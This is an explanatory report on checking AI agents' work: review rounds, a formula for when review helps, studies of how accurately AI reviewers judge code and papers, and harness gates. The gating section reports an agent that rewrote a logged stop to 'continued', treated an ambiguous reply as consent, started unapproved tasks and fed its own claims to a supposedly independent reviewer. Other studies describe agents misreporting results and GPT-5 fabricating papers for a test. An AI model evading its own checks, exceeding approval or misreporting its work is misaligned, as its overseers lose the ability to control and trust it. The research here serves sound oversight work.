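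A customer-service agent's actions can take effect during the run. A refund goes through as soon as the agent calls the refund tool, so analysis after the conversation ends can't prevent it. The company can reverse the payment, but some errors are harder to undo. The passenger with the wrong departure time may find out only at the airport and face a six-hour wait. To prevent such errors, the harness has to hold back the action or message during the run until a check has passed.

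Finding an error late can also waste work when nothing has left the agent's workspace. Sun and colleagues list "checking too late" as a failure that leads to waste. An error in the first experiment of a long project can make every later experiment worthless, even if an analysis at the end catches the error before publication.

Some evidence appears only after a change goes live, such as the checkout page's response time on real orders, so the team needs to analyse the run afterwards and be able to restore the old version. Later analysis can also improve the checks on future runs. A company that regularly compares a sample of finished conversations with its database collects the labelled examples needed to train a classifier like Advani's, and can keep retraining the classifier as its agents and policies change.

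## Reviewer rounds that send work back for revision

With reviewer rounds, an agent routinely fixes faults before it commits to a result. The reviewer, which may be a second model or a fresh copy of the first, is meant to improve the work as well as accept or reject it. But a revision can break something that was correct, so more rounds don't always produce better work.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

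In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that builds a complete application from a prompt of one to four sentences. It uses three agents, all running Claude:

- The planner expands the prompt into a product specification.
- The generator writes the code in sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator tests the application after each sprint and reports what is wrong with it.

Before writing any code for a sprint, the generator agrees with the evaluator on a contract that defines what "done" means for that feature. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they go back and forth until they agree. This makes it harder for the generator to settle for a weak test, as many DeployBench agents did, though both agents could still misunderstand the user in the same way.

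After the sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the application as a user would. It also checks the server and the database, then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a hard threshold, and a sprint that falls below any threshold goes back to the generator with detailed feedback.

The Anthropic engineer who built the harness tested it on a request for a retro video game maker, using Claude Opus 4.5. The planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. For comparison, a single agent worked from the same request. Its application looked reasonable at first, but the game didn't work. Characters appeared on screen but ignored all input. The harness produced a game that the engineer could play, although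 the character sometimes overlapped a platform, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the single-agent run.

This case report compares one run of the single agent with one run of the harness on the same prompt, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. The harness also had a planner and a far larger budget, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. For the same money, the engineer could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best game.

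In early runs, the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults, then decided they were minor after all and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs, finding judgments that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions. Even so, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

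When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and had the evaluator review the application only at the end of the build. The new model could do many tasks reliably without the evaluator, which had become "unnecessary overhead" on those tasks but still helped on harder ones. In a four-hour, $124 run that built a music production program, the evaluator's first review found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. The second review found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

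### When a round of review helps

A simple formula shows why a better writer gets less from the same reviewer. Suppose a draft is correct with probability p. A round of review and revision repairs a wrong draft with probability g and breaks a correct one with probability h. After the round, the work is correct if it was correct and stayed so, or if it was wrong and the round repaired it. The probability is

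p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g.

If a review round repairs 15% of wrong drafts (g = 0.15) and breaks 5% of correct ones (h = 0.05), a writer whose drafts are correct 50% of the time rises to 55%, because the round repairs 7.5 of every 100 drafts and breaks 2.5. A writer at 80% falls to 79% with the same reviewer, because only 20 of every 100 drafts are wrong, so the round repairs 3 and breaks 4.

The round helps only if (1 − p)g is greater than ph, which means that p must be below

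g / (g + h).

This break-even point is 75% in the example. It depends on the ratio of g to h, so even a reviewer that rarely repairs anything is useful if it almost never does damage.

Both rates depend on the reviewer's judgment and the writer's ability to revise. If the writer revises only what the reviewer rejects, h is the false rejection rate times the chance that revising a correct draft breaks it, and g is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer catches times the chance that revising a wrong draft fixes it. Even a reviewer that catches every error therefore doesn't help if the writer can't fix them. The next section covers how accurately AI reviewers judge work.

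If the rates stay the same, the formula predicts that each further round moves the share of correct work closer to the break-even point, whichever side it started on. In the example, the 50% writer goes to 55%, 59% and 62.2%, and the 80% writer to 79%, 78.2% and 77.6%, both approaching 75%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result and compared it with five rounds of self-correction by eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. The predicted curves fitted the measured ones closely. But the models only answered the same question again, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rates stay constant when a separate reviewer gives feedback.

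### Two coding models reviewing each other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted repairs and breakages separately, so their results can be put into the formula. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. Each model reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests then graded the returned program.

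| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Wrong drafts repaired (g) | Correct drafts broken (h) | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 82.8% |

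GPT-5.5's drafts were well below the break-even point with either reviewer (93% for Claude and 90% for GPT-5.5), so both helped a lot. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the break-even point was only 71%, and the review did harm.

The formula has to reproduce these totals, because the rates come from the same data. A real test is whether a reviewer's rates carry over from one writer to another, and here they did not. If GPT-5.5 had repaired and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own drafts, about 90% would have been correct after review, but the actual figure was 83%. One likely reason is that Claude failed only the hardest problems, where a reviewer also struggles. So a team can't assume that a reviewer measured on one model's drafts will do as well on another's. The rates for Claude's drafts are also imprecise, since only ten were wrong.

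Xiang and colleagues examined some of the changes by hand. Helpful reviews tended to fix one flaw and keep the rest of the program, while harmful ones often replaced a working method. In one case, GPT-5.5 discarded Claude's correct way of tracking a median and wrote a new one that failed. This pattern is only an impression, since the researchers did not count how often each reviewer rewrote a draft. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything, because their instructions made it produce a final program every time. A reviewer that can run tests might also do much better.

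Claude alone cost about half as much as a GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review ($0.23 versus $0.44 per problem). It was also correct more often (91.4% versus 89.7%), though the difference is only two problems. Someone with access to a stronger model should usually consider letting it do the work before paying for it to review a weaker model's work.

### Extra reviewers and a critic of the review

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested six methods on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role:

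| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| The writer criticises and revises its own code | 77% |
| One separate reviewer | 77% |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% |
| Three reviewers and a fourth agent that combines their reviews (MARS) | 82% |
| One reviewer and a critic of the review (Adversarial Review) | 87% |

The first four results differ by about two problems, which is too few to show a clear difference. In Adversarial Review, a reviewer examines the code and a critic then examines the review. The two exchange text until they agree or reach five rounds. The writer must wait until this exchange ends to revise the code, and then a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer and the critic agree at once that there are no faults.

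The critic may not explain all of the improvement, because Adversarial Review also allowed repeated revisions, while the writer revised its code only once with one or two plain reviewers. A fairer comparison would give a single reviewer the same number of rounds.

The critic also caused a new problem, which Qiu and Gill call false consensus. They compared each method's comments with those of human reviewers on a benchmark of 100 real code changes. Adversarial Review did worst, with an F1 score of 0.457, compared with about 0.50 for the others. F1 combines the share of a method's comments that were right with the share of the human comments it found. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Both agents then approved the faulty code, which would look to an outsider like two independent approvals.

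Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions so that the critic had to either cite code that contradicted the review or state that its objection had no such evidence. In the second case, the reviewer had to find code that settled the matter. This raised the score to 0.533, the best of any method. But they wrote the new instructions after studying failures on this benchmark and tested them on the same 100 changes, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

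On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, Adversarial Review solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without review. It solved 18 more issues but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. One of its failures shows how a review can break correct work. The task was to add a new option for writing a table to a file. The agent without review did this in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the run with review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the separate function for reading files. The critic did not object that this was outside the request, so the agent also changed that function, and the tests failed.

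### What useful feedback contains

The value of a review round depends heavily on whether the feedback gives the writer new information. *RefineBench* (2025) tested this on 1,000 problems with grading checklists. Models that revised their answers without guidance barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. With targeted feedback, large models reached nearly perfect answers within five turns. These models can evidently act on good feedback, but a reviewer in ordinary work has no checklist and may not know what is missing.

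Evidence from running the work can fill part of this gap. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) describes a system that develops software over several rounds. On 45 game-building tasks with GPT-5.5, the system scored 71.5 out of 100 after three rounds. It scored 65.2 without feedback based on evidence from earlier rounds, and 63.4 without updates to the plan. Telling an agent what went wrong therefore seems to help, but the agent also has to change its plan in response.

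*Trace2Eval* (2026) likewise found that specific feedback improved coding agents' work more than revision without guidance. Feedback seemed most useful when it named a concrete defect and a repair that the agent could verify. The work on some tasks still got worse, according to the paper because the agent did not always carry the repair through every affected part of the code.

### A critic that did worse than chance

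A critic can also do harm by sending a search in the wrong direction. In *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model acted as the critic in a search for a good machine-learning pipeline, meaning a combination of data preparation, model type and settings. The search had 96 pipelines to choose from and ran for eight rounds. In each round, the critic received the results so far, commented on them and chose the next pipeline to try. The search kept the best pipeline found. In the comparison without a critic, a program chose the pipelines at random.

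With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. In the worst case, the final pipeline had an AUROC of 0.68, versus 0.93 for random search. The critic found a good type of model in the first round and kept praising it, but proposed steadily worse alternatives.

The cause differs from the one in code review. The search kept its best pipeline, so a bad suggestion could not damage it. The critic did harm by using up rounds in which random choices would have tried better options. This explains why, when Du and colleagues deliberately planted errors, replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUROC by less than 0.005, while frequent errors in a consistently bad direction lowered it much more. A biased critic may therefore be worse than one that is merely unreliable.

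Stronger critics did less damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random search on all six datasets tested, but Llama-3.3-70B was still worse than random on five of them. The harm also largely disappeared on the three datasets where the researchers allowed 20 rounds and 250 pipelines. Even ideal guidance could gain only about 0.005 on these tasks, so a good critic had almost no chance to help. The same model call wrote the criticism and chose the next pipeline, so the study can't separate bad advice from bad choices.

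A simple gate raised the average result across six datasets from 0.0054 below random search to 0.0005 above it. Whenever the critic's last choice failed to improve on the best result, the program made the next choice at random. The gate needs a trustworthy score after every round, which a search has but a reviewer of an essay or a design does not.

### Self-review at each stage of research

Research involves several kinds of work, so it can show where revision helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer-science papers. Claude Code used Opus 4.6, Codex used GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code used K2.5. At each of three stages, the agent scored its own work and revised it up to three times if the score was too low. The table shows the share of revisions that raised or lowered the score, and the average change:

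| Agent | Idea | Experiments | Written paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% up, 0% down (+2.1) | 88% up, 4% down (+2.2) | 43% up, 23% down (0.0) |
| Codex | 35% up, 15% down (+0.4) | 78% up, 2% down (+2.0) | 64% up, 7% down (+1.5) |
| Kimi Code | 100% up, 0% down (+3.0) | 91% up, 0% down (+2.2) | 61% up, 5% down (+1.6) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-refinement works for ideas and experiments but has limited value for the written paper. Claude Code's results fit that conclusion well, but Codex's fit it less well because its papers improved more than its ideas. Experiments were the only part of the work that improved by about two points for all three agents, possibly because a failed experiment leaves an error message or a missing result, which gives the agent something definite to fix.

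All of these gains are doubtful because the scores come from the agents themselves. The agents also revised only low-scoring work. If a score is partly random, an unusually low one will tend to rise when the agent grades the same work again. Claude Code's papers showed no average gain despite this effect.

Kimi Code's scores rose in at least 91% of its revisions to ideas and experiments, yet 77% of its finished papers reported results or settings that did not match the underlying code and outputs. When all three agents reviewed every paper on a scale from 0 to 10, Kimi Code gave an average score of 5.7 and Codex gave 2.9. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. An agent that revises until its work passes its own review may therefore stop long before the work is sound.

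### When to stop reviewing

Many harnesses run a fixed number of rounds, whatever the state of the draft. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that five compulsory rounds of repair cut a small Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics questions from 70.0% to 11.6% in a stress test with a deliberately mismatched prompt. Five rounds raised the same model's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5% under favourable conditions. The break-even point was about 95% in the favourable setting and fell as low as 29% under stress, so no fixed number of rounds suits both.

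These stress tests are extreme. In six of the eight settings, repair broke 62% to 94% of correct answers, compared with 3% to 12% in the cross-review study. The tests show what can happen when a harness revises work whether or not it needs it, but not how often this happens with current agents.

Wu and colleagues propose stopping once the estimated chance that the current draft is correct reaches the break-even point. Their program runs a verifier on the draft eight times and combines the votes with known error rates. In the stress test, it averaged 0.72 repairs and ended with 72.2% correct. That is far better than five compulsory rounds, but not clearly better than no review. The method needs up to 300 labelled examples of drafts before and after repair, and it failed badly with a verifier that could hardly distinguish correct drafts from incorrect ones.

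For such cases, the paper suggests keeping the original draft unless a new version beats it by at least five of the eight votes. Across seven settings, this rule never scored more than two points below no review. When review worked well, the rule gave up some of the benefit. It reached 81.0% in the favourable setting, compared with 87.5% for five compulsory rounds.

A team can apply the same idea more simply by running one round of review on a sample of tasks with reliable hidden tests, then counting how many drafts the round repaired and how many it broke. If it broke at least as many as it repaired, the team should change the reviewer or drop it. Otherwise, the team can run a second round and count again, because the first round's result may not hold for the second.

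Later rounds often repair less because the easy errors are already gone. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports that agents had solved about 62% of image tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. The second attempt solved about 21% of the remaining tasks, the third about 17%, and the fourth and fifth about 8% each. These totals are cumulative, so they can't show whether a later attempt would have broken a correct answer. If breakages continue at the same rate while repairs become rarer, the break-even point falls with each round.

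*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes ending the revision loop once the meaning of successive drafts has stayed nearly the same for several rounds. This avoids revisions that only rephrase the text, but it doesn't show that the text is right, because a writer and a reviewer can settle on the same mistake.

When quality is a matter of taste, the harness should also keep the earlier versions. In Anthropic's experiments with website design, scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. However, a rule that stops once the design has settled might miss a more original one. The ninth version of a site for a Dutch art museum was a polished but unsurprising dark landing page. In the tenth round, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through, which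 the engineer considered a creative leap.

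## How well AI reviewers tell right work from wrong

A round of review helps only if the reviewer can tell wrong drafts from correct ones. Several studies measure this ability separately from the revision that follows. They give a reviewer finished work, ask it to accept or reject each piece, and compare the verdicts with an answer key. Accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending mostly on what the reviewer can check the work against.

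### What an acceptance is worth

Let p again be the share of work that is correct beforehand and a the false acceptance rate, and let s be the share of correct work that the reviewer accepts. The share of accepted work that is correct is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)a).

Suppose an agent's work is correct 70% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the correct work. If the reviewer also accepts 80% of the wrong work, then out of 100 pieces it accepts 66.5 correct ones and 24 wrong ones. About 73% of the accepted work is correct, only three points more than without a review. If the reviewer instead accepts 5% of the wrong work, it accepts 1.5 wrong pieces, and 98% of the accepted work is correct.

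Odds make the same result easier to see. Before the review, the odds that a piece is correct are 70 to 30. An acceptance multiplies these odds by s/a, which is about 1.2 for the first reviewer and 19 for the second. If a reviewer accepts correct and wrong work equally often, the multiplier is 1, so its acceptance carries no information, however strict it is. The lenient first reviewer can't improve much by accepting more correct work. Even if it accepted all the correct work, only 74% of what it accepted would be correct.

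### Ten models reviewing changes to real projects

The largest recent study gave discouraging results. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had coding agents work through sequences of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent started each request with the code it had left after the previous one, and hidden tests showed which requests it had got right.

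From these runs, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. A reviewer could write and run its own tests and use up to 60 model calls per review, but it could not see the hidden tests.

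| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
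| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Youden's J combines the two error rates into one number. It is the share of wrong work rejected plus the share of correct work accepted, minus 1. If every review ends in a verdict, J equals s − a, and reviews that end without one lower it slightly. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that accepts correct and wrong work equally often scores 0.

Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work, but they were no better at telling correct work from wrong. If 70% of an agent's work is correct, about 74% of the work that Opus 5.5 accepts will be correct. For GPT-6 Astra the figure is about 71%, and Astra rejects more than half of the correct work.

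Part of the explanation is that the reviewers lacked the hidden tests, which defined which work was right. Some of the wrong implementations had broken behaviour from earlier requests, and the tests for those requests were not in the project. The written requests may also have been unclear. A model wrote them from the hidden tests and three other models checked that they were sufficient, but no person has reviewed them yet. Unclear requests can't explain everything, though, because each wrong implementation came from an author that had solved the same request in another attempt. The errors were also difficult to find, since the code had been submitted as finished, usually after it passed its author's own tests.

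Running code did not make up for the missing information. Reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but counting only those reviews changed no error rate by more than two points. The best reviewer's tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs. The reviewers had to decide each test's expected answer from their own reading of the request, as the DeployBench agents did when they tested their own installations.

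The strict reviewers, the three GPT models, accepted their own work much more often than other models' work, even though nothing identified the author. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They were also about 30 percentage points more likely to accept their own correct work, so a general preference for familiar-looking code fits the results better than a failure to notice their own mistakes.

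### What an accurate verdict would be worth

Cuadron and Gupta also replaced the reviewer with the hidden tests. After each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with no reason given, and got one chance to repair its work. On average, the share of sequences that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%. For the two models tested, repeating this message helped less and less, and naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the message.

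False rejections did relatively little damage. In a test that rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% of the resulting repair rounds left the work passing. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting every second one erased most of the gain. A team can therefore accept a moderate false rejection rate if the reviewer catches real errors. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 58% is well above that.

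### Reviewers that see official test results

Reviewers do far better when someone else has already run a decisive test. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 try to fix 154 software issues from SWE-bench. Its fixes failed the projects' official tests in 101 cases, most often because the agent had left out something the issue required.

One issue asked that a database query in the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check that the value was in the list (True, False), along with a test. The check still accepts the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. A reviewer could miss this because the check looks sensible and is in the right place.

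Six models, most of them much weaker than the agent, reviewed the runs. In one condition, they saw an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions, but nothing had verified any of it. In the other, they also saw the result of the official tests. Guo and colleagues used 32 runs to choose how to present this result to each reviewer, and then tested the reviewers on the other 122:

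| Reviewer | Wrong work rejected: unchecked summary | Wrong work rejected: official test result | Correct work rejected: unchecked summary | Correct work rejected: official test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
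| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers lowered both of their error rates, and two judged all 122 runs correctly. When they had only the unchecked summary, all six rejected correct work about as often as wrong work.

However, the official tests also determined which work counted as correct. A reviewer that repeated the test result would have scored 100%, so the experiment shows that weak models can use a decisive result, not that they can judge code. Some of them had trouble even with that. In a separate set of runs, Guo and colleagues examined cases where a reviewer had wrongly rejected correct work. Each time, the reviewer claimed that the official tests had failed but cited evidence that they had passed. When a test gives a clear result, it is safer for a program to act on it directly.

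Evidence from official tests is rarely available, because the developers of these projects wrote those tests for fixes they had already made. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature has no such tests. The project's existing tests can show that the agent has broken something old, but they may not cover the new behaviour.

Guo and colleagues therefore tried to produce the evidence automatically. Their system first rejects empty submissions and changes that cause errors a code analyser can detect. A model then writes a test from the issue and the change. The system keeps the test only if the original code fails it, which suggests that the test checks for missing behaviour. It then accepts the change if the new code passes the test and rejects it otherwise. Llama-3.1 (8B) reviews everything that remains.

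On 121 held-out runs, this system caught 76% of the wrong work but also rejected 66% of the correct work. Only 30% of the changes accepted because they passed a test were correct, about the same share as among all non-empty submissions, so a pass did not improve the odds. A failing test was more useful, since 82% of the changes rejected this way were wrong. These tests settled only about 20 cases, so both percentages are rough. Most runs went on to the Llama reviewer, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections.

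### Short programs with complete requirements

AI reviewers can be very accurate on easier material. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models 1,036 short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones.

Even the second figure was too high, because some defective programs were labelled correct. The study repeated an earlier one by Jin and Chen, and Farrag found that part of their released checking code defined tests but never called them, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag fixed this and removed the mislabelled programs, then checked the programs that reviewers had still rejected. In all, 79 programs left after the first correction had real defects. Once these labels were also fixed, the false rejection rate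 was 3.7%. This may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in rejected programs.

These figures give a Youden's J of about 0.95, compared with at most 0.15 in BOBA. Farrag's programs are a few lines long, with a requirement that covers nearly everything that matters, so a reviewer can work through an example by hand. In BOBA, the reviewer had to judge a change to a whole project, and a capable agent had already overlooked the error. Stronger models don't explain the difference, since five of Farrag's six reviewers were small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored −0.02 in BOBA.

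Farrag also tested a reviewer that could run code, the Codex agent with GPT-6.2 Astra, on 300 of the Python programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). If 70 of 100 submissions were correct, this reviewer would accept about 57 of the correct ones and reject 13. Because the test included only 157 buggy programs, the actual false acceptance rate could be as high as 2.4%. Even at that rate, about 99% of the submissions accepted in this example would be correct.

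The agent made poor use of its ability to run code. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of these it first replaced the program under review with its own fix and then ran only the fix. A successful run of the fix doesn't show that the original was broken. All 171 reviews ended in a rejection. But running code may not have caused the agent's high false rejection rate of 18.2%, since GPT-6 Luna, a chat model from the same company, rejected 16.8% of the correct programs without any tools. The 18.2% figure predates the final corrections to the labels, so the true rate is probably lower.

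### Research papers and proposals

Some work has no tests a reviewer could run, so the reviewer judges it by how it reads. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without doing any experiments. It invented the data and used tricks such as exaggerating gains, choosing comparisons selectively, and hiding gaps in proofs. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. The researchers set the acceptance threshold using 200 real conference submissions, so that the reviewers would be about as selective as the conference.

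The reviewers accepted up to 82% of the fabricated papers, depending on the trick used. They often noticed that something was wrong but gave the paper a passing score anyway, so a program that reads only the score would miss the warning. Instructing the reviewers to look for fabrication helped little, and they detected it barely better than chance. These are 2025 models, and they saw only the paper. The model judge that Luo and colleagues tested did much better once it also had the logs and code, so the reviewers' weakness probably comes partly from not having them.

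Judging whether a research idea is good is harder than detecting fabrication because there is no definite answer to check against, only other people's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other. A model sees both proposals and has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

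The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is too wide to rank the models. Still, the results suggest that progress on other tasks has not carried over to this one.

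*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a much smaller gap. Its best-matching AI judge ordered pairs of research proposals the same way as a human panel 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for individual people. The AI judge did worse at picking the panel's favourite out of a group, succeeding 55% of the time compared with 70% for individual people. AI judges agreed with people more about a proposal's detail and clarity than about its novelty and feasibility. That could explain the difference from TASTE, because rewarding clarity works well when some proposals are much better written than others, but helps less when a single model wrote them all.

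### Evidence, model and instructions

A team that wants more accurate reviews can give the reviewer better evidence, use a different model or change the instructions. The evidence seems to matter most. Guo and colleagues tested six reviewers, ranging from a model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and measured how much more often each rejected wrong work than correct work. The difference was between −5 and 10 percentage points when the reviewers had the unchecked summary. It was between 44 and 100 points when they had the official test results, so the weakest model with test results was far more accurate than the strongest model without them.

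A reviewer that is allowed to run code may still lack this evidence. The BOBA reviewers ran tests in nearly every review, and Farrag's agent ran its own fixes, but none of them had an expected answer from a reliable source, such as the person who made the request, or an input on which the submitted program itself visibly fails.

The choice of model matters more when the reviewer can work out the answer. When Farrag asked reviewers to explain and fix any fault they found, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the correct programs, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. On the harder BOBA reviews, changing the model mostly changed how strict the reviewer was. Opus 5.5 was the best there too, but it accepted 77% of the wrong work.

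Instructions also mainly affect how strict a reviewer is, but making it stricter can be worthwhile when it approves almost everything. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B recognised every sound research proposal under standard instructions but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Harsher instructions raised this to 55.6%, while the share of sound proposals it recognised fell to 74.4%. If 70% of proposals were sound, the harsher instructions would raise the sound share of accepted proposals from 71% to 80%, but the model would reject about a quarter of the sound ones. The change helped because the model could partly tell sound proposals from unsound ones once it stopped approving almost everything, which the strict reviewers in BOBA could not do.

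Instructions can also make a rejection more useful. Asking Farrag's reviewers for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections from 3.7% to 5.9%, measured against the corrected labels, and hardly changed how many bugs they caught. But when they correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. The extra false rejections are worth it for a developer who will read the explanation and try the fix, but not for a harness that uses only the verdict.

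## Checks that block an agent from stopping or moving on

Tests and reviews are only advice if the agent decides what to do about them. An agent might get a review listing three bugs, fix two and stop. A gate takes that decision away, because the harness doesn't end the run or start the next stage until the work passes.

An instruction doesn't block an agent, however strictly it is worded. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite an experiment by Dhruv and colleagues on agent loops with a maximum number of iterations. When only the prompt stated the maximum, loops ran past it, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. A simple counter in the harness would have stopped that loop at 30.

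### A workflow enforced only by instructions

In their own study, Abdo and Brom examined how an agent handles rules that it must enforce on itself, using Claude Code on nine pieces of work in seven projects, including a Fortran program, two books and the paper itself. A main agent gives each task to a subagent, with a list of files the subagent may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. If a file that no task listed has changed, the main agent must stop work. The same model therefore runs the check, records the result and decides whether to obey it.

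The main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, but the check stopped the work in only four of these cases. In another case, the main agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to "yes, continued". The script edited the wrong row, so the stop is still in the log, but the agent went on to the next block.

Of the 11 undeclared changes, a cloud-sync program caused six, and the authors had requested or authorised three others during the work. Only one came from a subagent acting on its own initiative, and the check stopped the work that time. The rule therefore mostly produced false alarms, which an agent often had good reason to ignore, but an agent allowed to do so could also dismiss a real alarm.

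The main agent asked the authors whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewer, acting as a separate check, reported that nobody had approved these tasks. The main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking the authors, who later ordered it to undo the replacement.

The reviewer was also less independent than intended. It was supposed to receive only the location of a document and the stage of the work, but 39 of 81 recorded review requests included text from the main agent, such as claims that it had fixed earlier faults.

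Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs. They also didn't compare it with a workflow that lacked the checks. The study therefore can't show how much damage real gates would have prevented. They suggest that ordinary software should compare the files and enforce the stop, but they haven't tested this.

### Goals in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both have a `/goal` command that keeps an agent working until a stated condition holds. Claude Code also has Stop hooks, which are checks that a developer attaches to the moment when the agent finishes responding. The designs differ in who decides that the work is complete, and on what evidence:

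| Design | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's `/goal` | A small model separate from the agent | The conversation, including any test output in it |
| A Stop hook with a script | The script | Whatever the script reads or runs |
| Codex Goals | The agent itself, after an audit | Files, test results and other outputs that the agent has inspected |

With `/goal` in Claude Code, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to the small model after each turn. Anthropic lists three answers that this model can give, along with a brief explanation:

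- **Not yet met.** The agent starts another turn, guided by the model's explanation.
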